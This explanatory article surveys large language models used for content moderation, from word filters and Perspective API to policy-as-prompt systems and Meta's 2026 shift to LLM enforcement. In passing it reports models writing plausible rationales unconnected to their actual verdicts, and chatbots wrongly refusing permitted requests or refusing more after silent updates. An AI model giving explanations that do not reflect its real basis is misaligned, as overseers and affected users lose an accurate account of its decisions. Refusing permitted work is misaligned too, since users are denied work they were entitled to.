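# Language models as judges of acceptable speech

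## What does it mean to let a language model decide what people may say?

Content moderation means deciding, under a set of rules, whether to remove, restrict, label or leave alone what a user has said. Social networks moderate posts, newspapers moderate reader comments, and online shops moderate reviews and listings. For years people made these decisions with help from fairly simple software. Around 2023, companies began handing some of them to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can then follow written instructions, so a company can give it a set of rules and a post and ask whether the post breaks the rules.

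This also happens outside platforms. Public officials have asked chatbots to pick out suspect humanities grants and library books, and chatbots regularly decline to write things their users request. In each case the answer depends partly on written rules and partly on what the model learned in training about what is acceptable.

### Why platforms automated

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to explain their moderation decisions and give users a way to complain. Its definition of content moderation, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, covers moderation "whether automated or not". Platforms must file a "statement of reasons" for their decisions, and in September 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, or about 245 a second, from 367 active platforms. Software alone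 made 43% of the decisions. Some of the statements concern goods more than speech, since unsafe or prohibited products are the second most reported kind of violation.

Reviewing every upload to a large platform by hand would take a huge staff. TikTok removed 184 million videos in the first three months of 2026, about 0.5% of everything users uploaded, according to *TikTok removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan* (2026), a report by Pakistan's national news agency, APP. That implies about 37 billion uploads. If a person spent ten seconds on each, TikTok would need roughly 200,000 full-time reviewers. Automated tools detected and removed 178 million of the 184 million videos, and TikTok later restored 8.8 million videos.

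Automation also spares people some grim work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that has long criticised automated moderation, considers this the main benefit of automation, because human moderators look at horrific material, often for little pay, and many suffer for it. EFF adds that the people who label training data for the models face much the same conditions. In 2017 Facebook described its use of AI against violent extremist content as "fairly recent". Three years later the pandemic cut the human workforce while social media use rose, and platforms relied much more on automated moderation. EFF asked at the time that the change be temporary, but it was not.

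### Word lists, classifiers and written policies

The oldest tools match words against a list. In 1995 the internet provider AOL banned the word "breast" from its public boards, then relented after breast cancer patients protested for several days, according to *AOL Censors Gay Video Titles, Finds "Buns" Acceptable but "Studs" Too Sleazy* (1995), by the American civil-liberties group ACLU. This kind of error, in which a moderation system treats permitted speech as breaking the rules, is called a false positive. When AOL opened in Britain in 1996, its filter rejected residents of Scunthorpe because the town's name contains an obscenity. Customer support told one resident that he now lived in "Sconthope" for sign-in purposes, according to *What Made Scunthorpe Famous* (Smith, 2016).

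Human judgment at AOL was hardly more predictable. The same ACLU bulletin describes a manager who cut dozens of titles from a gay video shop's catalogue. When asked for the guidelines, the manager said that there were no written standards for advertisements and that the test was whether an ad had the right "look and feel".

Classifiers came next. A classifier learns from labelled examples to score text for one category, such as hate speech. People mark thousands of comments as acceptable or not, and a program works out which features go with each mark so that it can score new comments. Early classifiers counted words. Later ones represented each word as a string of numbers, with similar numbers for words with similar meanings, so they could detect insults that weren't in their labelled examples. These still did badly with negation ("is not an idiot") and with harmless words used as insults;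 *The History of Automated Text Moderation* (2023) gives the example "your brain is a bowl of jello". From 2018, classifiers built on early language models did better because they could represent whole sentences.

The best-known classifier is Perspective API, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017. Websites sent it comments, and it returned a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1 for each. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*). Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The labelling instructions were looser and let labellers mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone or for its likely effect alone. Perspective learned from those labels, so it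 applied the looser norm. It also scored each text in isolation, so the same sentence got the same score whoever wrote it and wherever it appeared. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

Language models changed where the written rules enter the process. With a classifier, the rules guide the people who label posts, but the software never receives the rules. With an LLM, the platform puts the rules and the post into the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) named this method, which appeals to platforms because it is fast. To change its policy on jokes about self-harm, for example, a platform can edit a sentence instead of commissioning new labels and retraining. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta,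 reports that going from a few hundred expert labels to a few thousand usually takes several months.

When a platform gives a model its policy, the model interprets the words using everything it learned in two stages of training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, it repeatedly predicts the next word across an enormous body of general text, mostly from the web, and so learns which words people use together and in what contexts. In post-training, developers train it further on examples and on human or machine preferences, which shapes how it answers and what it refuses. Developers can also use post-training to specialize a model in one task. Liu and colleagues had general models judge posts repeatedly, rewarded good judgments, and found that a few hundred examples often worked as well as tens of thousands had under the older method of training models to copy labelled answers.

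Meta's Llama Guard, for example, takes a list of hazard categories and labels text "safe" or "unsafe". OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, takes whatever policy the user writes and returns a decision with an explanation. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes both products, but points out that general-purpose models rank their instructions and put those of the company that built the model above those of the platform using it.

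### The end of Perspective

Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Sites that relied on Perspective will get no help moving to a replacement. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, treat the closure as a sign of the wider shift to language models. The shift also appears in *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, where one reply points users to a general AI feature that does the same job and lets each community set its own terms.

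Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all used Perspective to score their chatbots' output and to cut harmful text from training data, its chief engineer told Tech Brew in *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used it to filter training text and 61 that used it to grade finished models. Some of Perspective's errors about what counts as toxic probably passed into the systems now replacing it.

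### One post, step by step

Most large platforms use old and new tools together. Neumann and colleagues describe classifiers as the first line of moderation almost everywhere, with people handling edge cases and appeals. Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it had been testing more advanced AI for enforcement. In its *Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with California's attorney general, TikTok names keyword lists, classifiers and LLMs among its tools, and says it is "starting to use" the LLMs. The example below follows the order of events in that filing, but the post, the rule and the scores are invented.

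An amateur photographer writes: "Shot three herons before breakfast. Pictures tonight." The platform forbids posts that celebrate killing protected wildlife.

Automated tools screen the post before anyone else can see it. They check it against keyword lists and known banned material, and run classifiers over it. Most posts pass and go up at once. This one has "shot" next to the name of an animal, so the system sends it to a language model.

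The prompt that the model receives joins an instruction, the policy and the post. In the sample prompt that Liu and colleagues print, the content also comes with the account's name, its self-description, its stated country, its follower count and some recent posts, which is a good deal more than Perspective ever got. The model works through the policy in writing and produces a verdict, and the system takes from it a probability that the post breaks the rule. The system counts the post as a violation if

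$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{instruction, policy, post}) \geq \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the platform tunes on examples with known answers. A lower $\tau$ catches more real violations and more innocent posts along with them. Choosing it looks like engineering, but it settles how many wrongful removals the platform will accept for each violation it catches.

If the photographer's profile mentions cameras, the model might return 0.1, and the post goes up. Suppose instead that the profile is blank and the score is 0.7. This platform automatically removes only posts that score above 0.95 and sends those between 0.5 and 0.95 to a moderator. The moderator, working through a queue, also interprets the post as being about a gun and removes it, so human review doesn't guarantee the right decision. TikTok uses a similar system, removing content automatically when confidence is high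 and sending the rest to human reviewers. Platforms can also take milder steps than removal. TikTok, for instance, may keep a video up but leave it out of its main recommendation feed.

In the EU, the platform must then tell the photographer that it has removed the post and why, citing the law or term of service it relied on, as the European Commission explains. TikTok also lets users appeal to human moderators. A photographer who appeals and mentions the camera will probably get the post back, but only after people have lost interest in the herons.

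A language model can also draft the explanation for a decision, which is one of its selling points. But a fluent explanation in a notice may not give the actual basis for the decision. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a model only for reaching the right verdict, its written reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. They also found models writing plausible rationales to fit the verdict, without grounding them in the post.

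### Platforms, officials and chatbots

The heron post belongs to the most familiar setting, in which a platform judges what its users publish. The platform's policy staff write the norm, and models and moderators apply it. The company that built the model also influences the norm. Wisniak (2025), in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, distinguishes developers, who choose the training data and the safeguards, from deployers such as social networks, who adapt the finished model. Since a few developers supply many deployers, a choice made in training can affect many platforms at once. The system can harm speakers and anyone who would have wanted to read their posts by removing too much, or the targets of abuse by removing too little.

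When a public official uses a chatbot to judge a book or a project, the government is acting, so constitutional limits apply that do not bind a private company. The rule should come from a statute or an order, but the official may convey it to the model only as a question typed into a chat window. The model sorts the books or projects, and the official acts on the result. An author then loses readers, or a scholar loses funding, for work that may have broken no rule.

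In the remaining setting, a chatbot declines to write something, which developers call a refusal. The developer sets the norm through post-training and written usage policies, and the model applies it as it answers, usually with no moderator involved. There is no post to restore, because the text does not exist yet. A user whom the model wrongly refuses can rephrase, try another company's model or give up. The user generally gets a polite sentence rather than the statement of reasons that a platform in Europe would owe. If the model helps when it should have refused, the harm may well fall on someone outside the conversation.

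Critics have four worries about letting language models decide what people may say. Models may judge speakers of some dialects and members of some communities more harshly than others for saying the same things. People may have no way to know in advance what a model will forbid. Someone whom a model wrongly silences may find nobody able to explain the decision or reverse it. And once a few widely used models apply the same norms, a society may find those norms hard to change.

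## Where do a model's ideas of acceptable speech come from?

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a raw score and turning the scores into probabilities. Moderation systems make use of this. The prompt ends with a question, such as whether the post breaks the policy, and the system compares the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". If those scores are $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$, then

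$$P(\text{violates}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})}}$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. The operator then acts on every post above its threshold. Chance and Chang say that Google's moderation model ShieldGemma works this way, with a threshold of 0.5. They add that OpenAI's moderation tool also returns scores, but that outsiders cannot see its threshold for a violation.

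### One post, two drafts of a rule

Suppose a platform is choosing between two drafts of its hate-speech policy. The permissive draft removes a post only if it explicitly dehumanizes people because of their religion, race or a similar trait, and allows posts that are only rude. The strict draft removes anything that might offend any group, whatever the writer meant, and includes the instruction "When in doubt, remove." Both are condensed from prompts that Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei tested on real models in *Alignment Inertia* (2026).

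A user posts: "Every Baptist I've met is a sanctimonious bore." The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| What the prompt contains | Gap between scores | P(violates) | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy, only the question whether to remove the post | 1.4 | 0.80 | Removed | Removed |
| Permissive draft | 0.4 | 0.60 | Removed | Stays up |
| Strict draft | 3.0 | 0.95 | Removed | Removed |

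The permissive draft lowers the score, as it should. But the model started at 0.80, so the score stays above the 0.5 threshold and the platform removes a post that the policy plainly allows. The platform could raise the threshold to 0.7, but that would apply to every post and let some real violations through.

Language models have default standards for acceptable speech before they are given any rules. Barreto and her colleagues at eBay tested two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, on 500 posts that human labellers had sorted into hateful, merely offensive and neither. When asked to remove or allow the posts without any rules, Llama removed 75% and Mistral 83%, although 30% of the posts were neither hateful nor offensive. The researchers then gave the models the permissive policy. Llama now allowed 67% of the merely offensive posts it had previously removed, and Mistral allowed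 82%, but both still removed the rest.

I would trust these figures more than the paper's headline rate, which puts Llama's compliance with the permissive policy at only 51%.

The headline rate counts every post the model initially removed. This includes the hateful posts, which the researchers' key marks for removal under either policy, so a model that kept them down was following instructions.

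With health claims, Llama departed from the policy in the opposite direction, by continuing to allow content. It had allowed many claims that the dataset labels false or mixed. Under a strict policy of removing anything without clear mainstream medical support, it removed only about one in six of them. Mistral, under the same policy, removed most of the ones it had allowed.

### Text from the web

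Pretraining is the earliest influence on a model's ideas of acceptable speech. The pretraining text is full of people objecting to what others have said, although nobody labels the text itself as acceptable or unacceptable. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (Yu, Knox and Wang, 2026) gives the example of news stories, press releases and library policy debates about attempts to remove particular books from school shelves. A model therefore learns to connect a title with controversy before anyone trains it to be careful. Later training affects whether it mentions the controversy, adds a warning or declines to answer. This account is plausible, but Yu and colleagues studied only finished models and did not test the stages separately.

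A model's training text becomes dated. Neumann and colleagues describe model decisions as resting on "a warped mirror of past language". When a community changes how it uses a word, a model may still apply the old usage.

Only the developer can change what goes into pretraining, and a thorough change requires retraining the model. Outsiders can inspect the training text only if the developer publishes it, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models. Most research on where models' opinions come from therefore relies on a few open models, which are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

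### Raters and company guidelines

In post-training, raters write sample answers or choose the better of two. Their answers and choices shape the model, and reflect both their own sense of what is rude or dangerous and the developer's instructions. Someone who sees only the finished model cannot tell these two influences apart, and platforms are usually in that position. Barreto and colleagues point out that a company building on someone else's model typically cannot see the provider's policy text or the criteria its labellers used.

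Providers can also change what a model will say after releasing it. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system to detect such changes. It regularly gives chatbots Wikipedia text on 421 social issues, including gun policy and topics that China censors, and asks them to repeat it. Refusals were rare, between 1.2% and 3.9% depending on the model. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 would refuse less than earlier models, and it did refuse less than GPT-4.1.

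Other changes came without an announcement. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing substantially more text about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 started refusing text about medication abortion. Both models were already in public use, so new pretraining is unlikely to explain the changes. OpenAI probably changed something after pretraining, such as by adding a filter or doing further tuning, but Dai and colleagues could observe only the outputs.

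Governments also influence these guidelines. Dai and colleagues note that China requires AI companies to produce content that reflects "core socialist values". In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the federal government would contract only for models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral".

### Does pretraining supply the norms?

Two studies from 2023 shaped the early debate. Santurkar and others compared models' answers to opinion surveys with the public's, and Feng and others traced political bias in models to the political content of their pretraining text. Researchers still cite both studies but sometimes draw different conclusions from them. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, present Santurkar's finding as evidence that models echo the groups who write much of the web, while Yu and colleagues present it as evidence that models reflect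 the people who annotated their training data.

Comparing a base model, which has had only pretraining, with its post-trained version is one way to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. Bladon and Bent did this for seven pairs of models from seven companies. They described incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft after it crossed the border, and asked the models which side had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and asked which side had acted *less* justifiably, so that a habit of answering "A" would not be mistaken for bias toward one country.

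Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. Post-training then moved six of the seven families in the direction one would guess from the developer's home country. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 shifted the most. Its base version showed no significant preference for or against China, while its chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Pretraining text alone can't easily explain this difference, since both versions had the same pretraining text. The evidence for the general pattern is weaker, because six matches out of seven could arise by chance about one time in eight, and Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China.

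Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about domestic politics. They sampled the training text of three open models and found that every dataset had between 1.7 and 6.3 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. They then compared the text's stance with the models' stance on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. The average correlation was 0.88, and it was already above 0.9 for the base version of OLMo 3, the only model for which they had data from every training stage.

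A correlation over eight issues is weak evidence and does not prove cause. The pretraining datasets also closely resemble one another, and the post-training data leans the same way as they do on every issue, so a model whose views came entirely from post-training would still correlate well with the pretraining text. The study makes it hard to believe that pretraining contributes nothing, but it cannot show how much each stage contributes.

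In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) also used OLMo 3 to follow preferences through each stage of training. They asked for thousands of arbitrary choices. When asked to choose a random popular butterfly, the model always answered "Monarch", and its answer was nearly always the same when the request was for something like a picture for a birthday invitation. When asked for a random number, it usually answered 42, but that preference mostly disappeared when the question was about a raffle ticket.

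Preferences that survive rewording, like the butterfly one, appeared on 9.8% of questions after pretraining and 12.6% at the end of post-training. Preferences that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%, so they made up most of what post-training added. Even among the most stable preferences, though, more than a third of the answers after the first stage of post-training differed from the base model's favourite. The butterfly question also differs from questions about hate speech, because people don't have strong feelings about which butterfly a model picks and developers are unlikely to have trained a model against a particular one.

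These studies may disagree partly because base models, which continue text and have not learned to answer questions, are hard to test. When Bladon and Bent asked the Mistral base model to choose A or B, it put less than 0.1% of its probability on either letter. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compares how well base and post-trained models imitate human annotators, and one large base model in that study gave usable answers to only 19 of 120 items. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model that looks neutral may have a preference that the test failed to detect.

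A post-trained model may still have an association that it has learned not to express. In its review of earlier work, *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reports that post-trained models often show less explicit social bias, but that implicit bias may persist.

The clearest evidence about moderation itself comes from *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026). Majumdar, Paul and colleagues gave the written policy of the social network Bluesky to Llama 4, a general-purpose model, and to Llama Guard, which Meta had tuned further to apply the company's own list of hazards. On a random sample of posts, Llama Guard scored 0.24 on F1 and Llama 4 scored 0.44. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls both when a model flags harmless posts and when it misses harmful ones. The two models have a common origin and received the same policy, so the extra tuning is the most likely reason for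 the difference.

On this evidence, a model's norms do not come from pretraining alone. Pretraining supplies associations, some of them durable, and post-training can amplify them, hide them or lead the model to a different verdict. No experiment here compared the same model's moderation decisions before and after post-training, which Barreto and colleagues list as future work.

### The platform's prompt

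The prompt is the only influence that a platform fully controls, since its staff can read and edit every word, though they have a much harder time knowing what an edit will do.

Palla and colleagues, who work at Spotify, tested this with 2,115 requests for playlists that users of a music service had typed. Moderators had labelled each request as acceptable or assigned it to a category such as hate, self-harm or sexual content. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the category descriptions and asked it to sort the requests. Then they rewrote the descriptions while trying to keep the meaning the same. One version changed only the punctuation. Others were more concise, wordier, split into sections and bullet points, or written for a human annotator. They ran each version five times.

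The version with sections and bullet points was the most accurate, and the wordy one was the least. Putting the same policy into different file formats also changed the results. The repunctuated policy was right 78.90% of the time and the concise one 78.97%, a difference well within chance, yet the model's verdicts on some requests differed between them. A platform that checked only overall accuracy would see no reason to prefer either version, but its choice would determine whether some users got a playlist or a refusal.

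Palla and colleagues explain why this matters more with prompts than it did with classifiers. A classifier learned from thousands of labelled examples, so a badly phrased sentence or a careless labeller usually had little effect. A prompt's wording has to convey the whole policy. When a decision goes wrong, it is difficult to tell whether the fault lies in the policy, the model's interpretation of it or some interaction between them. They suggest recording every change to a prompt and the reason for it, much as programmers do with code.

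They also worry that policy writers will start to prefer rules that a model handles well over rules that suit the community. They compare this to American television in the 1950s and 1960s, when a standard code pushed local stations towards the same mainstream norms. The experiment does not test whether this happens. It used one small model, one kind of very short text and prompts written for research, so the effects may be larger or smaller on a large platform with a newer model.

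Neumann and colleagues address the worry about communities in a short workshop paper that presents an argument but no experiment. They expect better models to overcome many current weaknesses, such as bias and poor performance outside English, but argue that a prompt alone will still not fully control what a model does. The ranking of instructions adds to the difficulty, because other instructions may take priority over the rules a forum pastes into a prompt, and the forum may never see some of them.

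Their main concern is how using a model affects the people who moderate. On a large platform, specialists draft a policy, moderators try it on real cases, and the policy changes as a result. In a volunteer-run community, the same people often write, debate and enforce the rules. If a model enforces them instead, the volunteers stop seeing the hard cases and gradually lose the knowledge they would need to revise the rules. They may keep the prompt secret so that users can't game it. They may also reword their guidelines to stop the model misreading them, which lets the software begin to shape the community's norms.

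These are predictions, and a community could avoid some of the predicted outcomes by having volunteers review a sample of decisions. Neumann and colleagues recommend that models only assist or supplement human deliberation, and that anyone using a prompt test how much rewording it changes the verdicts. Palla and colleagues' results suggest that this test is worth running.

### Would a detailed enough policy solve the problem?

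An obvious reply is that platforms should write better rules. If a model falls back on its own norms where the policy is vague, a policy that covers every case should prevent this.

When Palla and colleagues added facts and examples to their category descriptions, average accuracy rose, though unevenly across categories. A wordier version that added no information did not help. Majumdar and colleagues found that detail also helped on Bluesky posts. Models given only the names and short definitions of forbidden categories flagged far more posts than human labellers did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging and raised F1 by up to 25%. So a platform that gives a model one vague sentence gets a lot of the model's own opinion, and can reduce it by writing more detailed rules.

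Even with all 177 rules of the detailed policy in the prompt, the best model, Google's Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of only 0.60 on random posts. It caught about two thirds of the posts that the labellers considered harmful, and they considered nearly half of the posts it flagged fine. These rates are rough because the sample contained only about 27 harmful posts. Majumdar and colleagues also asked two open models to cite the rules behind their decisions, and 40% of the rules never appeared in either model's citations. Some of those rules may not have applied to any post in the sample, but including a rule in the prompt still doesn't guarantee that it affects a verdict. In a similar result on reclaimed slurs, Chance and Chang found that adding definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions.

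Detailed rules also leave some cases unclear, to people as well as to models. When two models disagreed about a Bluesky post, two of the researchers independently judged which model had made the better decision, and they agreed with each other only modestly more often than chance. *Bending the Rules*, by Keydar, Mor and colleagues, argues that Facebook's hate-speech policy has become more rule-like while its AI enforcement seems to work more like case-by-case judgment.

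The best answer to the objection may be to train a model to follow whatever policy it receives. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe a small model trained on policies that contradict one another. If one policy forbids a post and another allows it, the model can't succeed by memorizing that the post is bad, and has to use the text of the policy. They report that CoPE matches or beats much larger models across seven kinds of harmful content, though its developers ran that evaluation themselves. The approach still shows that a model's resistance to a platform's rules results partly from how developers choose to train it.

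CoPE's developers describe it as following "clearly unambiguous" instructions, and a model needs its own norms least when its instructions are clear. But under a policy that forbids "disrespect", a model has to decide whether "sanctimonious bore" is disrespectful. To do so, CoPE would have to draw on what it learned from its training examples and from Gemma 2, the Google model its developers started with.

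## Do language models moderate better than the people and tools they replace?

A human moderator deciding whether "sanctimonious bore" is disrespectful also relies on personal norms. Majumdar and colleagues counted 26,298 words in Meta's written rules, which take nearly two hours to read, and nobody can reread them for every post. A fair test therefore compares language models with the reviewers and software that did the job before them.

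Those reviewers often work in poor conditions. Keydar and colleagues note that public outcry over the reviewers' treatment helped push platforms towards AI. Critics have called Sama, Meta's longtime moderation contractor in Africa, a sweatshop (Harrison Dupré, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026). Another contractor, in Barcelona, laid off 2,062 people in 2025. More than half had started legal action alleging that their pay depended on their language and origin (The Straits Times, *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs*, 2026). APC, a network of digital-rights groups, says in its commentary *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* that users also suffered from chronic understaffing, inconsistent enforcement and slow appeals.

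In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) measured how well the old mix of people and classifiers moderated hate speech on Twitter. They collected every public tweet posted on 21 September 2022 and drew a sample of 540,000 in eight languages. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet in the sample. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter had removed hateful tweets only slightly more often than other tweets, and it showed no sign of prioritising violent ones. It did much better against scams and pornography, so the company's priorities probably explain some of this failure.

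Older systems also removed a lot of content they should have left up. In December 2024 Meta was taking down millions of items a day, and one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025).

### Meta's change of system

Meta first reduced its moderation errors mostly without language models. In January 2025 it announced that it would allow more speech. It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, required more confidence before removing content and sometimes added another layer of review. By the end of March it had halved its mistakes in the United States, and in August Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. Meta acknowledged that graphic violence became somewhat more common on Facebook, partly because of the effort to reduce mistakes.

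The company was testing LLMs at the same time. In May 2025 it reported that models trained on its rules were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas", which it did not name. It already used LLMs to take posts out of review queues when it was highly confident that the posts broke no rules. In December, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) set out a plan to move to the new models over the next few years, after one test in which they detected celebrity impersonation better than both human reviewers and the existing software.

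Meta (2026) announced the wider change on 19 March. It said that in early tests, one system had caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another had found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. The new systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. Meta would rely less on outside vendors. These had included Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). People would still write the policies and make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

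By June, LLMs had replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, and the company planned for them to handle nine in ten for some types of content by the end of the year. These figures come from a Financial Times report that heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarizes. The newspaper's sources said the main aim was to save billions of dollars to help pay for Meta's investment in AI. Meta denied this and said that in its tests, LLMs made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations.

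Meanwhile, Meta cut some 8,000 jobs in the spring, a tenth of its workforce, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026), and APC notes that the cuts reached the teams responsible for platform integrity. Contractors were the first moderators to lose their jobs. In February, Meta also ended a contract that had employed more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators, who label training data, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). Meta had considered deeper cuts, which would have shrunk many teams across the company by as much as 60% and given their work to AI agents, but it dropped the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology fell short, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*.

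According to Harrison Dupré, Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the AI systems missed nuance, particularly outside English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. One employee called the change "really a mess" and described trying to contact teams that turned out to no longer exist. Another said that users with complicated cases now found it much harder to reach anyone who could help, even if they knew someone at the company. In June, an insider had similarly complained that the models removed or hid harmless posts, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's AI was deleting whole accounts by mistake.

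### What Meta's figures measure

Meta answered the Guardian with the same two numbers, 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found. Both are relative to human reviewers, but the statement did not include the reviewers' error rate. Suppose reviewers make 100 removals and 10 are wrong, which is close to the rate Meta reported for its whole system in late 2025. A model that found 10% more violations and made 13% fewer mistakes would make 99 correct removals and 8.7 wrong ones, so the share of removals that are wrong would fall from 10% to about 8%.

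Meta compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, according to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (Meta, 2026), so a mistake is probably a decision that these reviewers would not have made under Meta's rules. Readers cannot tell from the figure whether the rules are good, or whether the wrongly removed posts were holiday photos or reports from a war.

The average also hides differences between kinds of content. If mistakes fell by more than 60% for sexual solicitation but by only 13% on average, the models must do much less well elsewhere, unless that early test was unrepresentative. They may do worse than people in some areas. Meta's best published results concern scams, impersonation and solicitation, where the decision usually depends on a fact, such as whether an account really belongs to a celebrity. The March announcement included no figures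 for hate speech or satire.

It is also unclear which model the figures describe. Around the time the Financial Times published them, Meta was telling staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Five months later, Meta gave the same figures as the results of its "latest tests".

Meta and its employees could both be right. A model can make fewer mistakes overall but more in Amharic or about jokes. Employees mostly hear about the mistakes, so their accounts can't show how common mistakes are, but they suggest where to look for them.

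The models' training may help explain both the gains and the complaints. They learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions, including decisions on appeals. Training on thousands of people's decisions can average out the mistakes of any one tired reviewer. But a model would also learn any mistake that most of the reviewers shared, and comparing it with experienced reviewers might not reveal that mistake. Software errors can also affect many users at once. Meta disclosed that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

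The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions and issue recommendations, cautiously welcomed the March announcement. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, hoped for fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users, enforcement on a scale that people cannot match, less exposure of reviewers to horrific material, and better moderation in languages with little training data. They also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, may be biased or make things up, and may not keep pace with a fast-moving crisis. They were uneasy about LLMs deciding what speech stays up without human rights at the core of the decision, a concern that better accuracy alone would not settle.

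Meta was asked for regular audits based on actual performance and for publication of its test results. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that the Board has since gained early, confidential access to the new system and is preparing guidance for the whole industry.

### Independent tests

The best independent comparison of language models with a moderation system in use is a study of Bluesky, which combines classifiers with human moderators. Majumdar and colleagues compared Bluesky's decisions on 1,000 random posts with their own labels, then gave several models the same posts and Bluesky's detailed policy.

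| System | Harmful posts caught | Flags that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation | 12% | 100% | 0.22 |
| Gemma 4 (open model) | 67% | 42% | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 67% | 55% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 | 58% | 31% | 0.41 |

The best model nearly tripled Bluesky's F1 score, but the gain came entirely from catching more harmful posts. In this sample, Bluesky missed most of the harmful posts but made no wrongful removals, while 69% of GPT-5.6's flags were wrong. Users who mainly fear wrongful removal would therefore prefer the old system, and those who mainly fear abuse would prefer any of the models.

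The models also did well on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had left alone but that closely resembled posts it had moderated. The researchers judged about 35% of these harmful, and Gemini caught 87% of the harmful ones. Bluesky necessarily caught none of them, because the sample excluded posts it had moderated. None of the four models flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified organizations such as news outlets and universities, though that is an easy test. Gemini was also cheap, at roughly a cent a post.

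Two of the researchers labelled every post, and a third settled disagreements. Bluesky does not publish the rules that its human moderators follow, so the researchers gave the models rules from the company whose classifiers Bluesky uses. Some of Bluesky's apparent misses may therefore have occurred because its moderators were following different rules. Many of the labels also concern nudity and gore in pictures, so they provide little evidence of how models handle opinions.

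Results depend heavily on the test. The models in *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) averaged an F1 of 0.92 on hate speech that a language model wrote for testing, but scored between 0.53 and 0.66 on a hate-speech dataset that people labelled.

Tonneau and colleagues compared GPT-5.1, a leading language model, with Perspective API and several open classifiers on ordinary tweets, in which hate is rare. No system caught most of the hate while leaving most other speech alone. GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hate only by flagging a great deal of harmless speech, so it had the same trade-off that limited older tools. The researchers gave it no worked examples and took only one verdict per tweet, so a careful platform could probably get better results from it.

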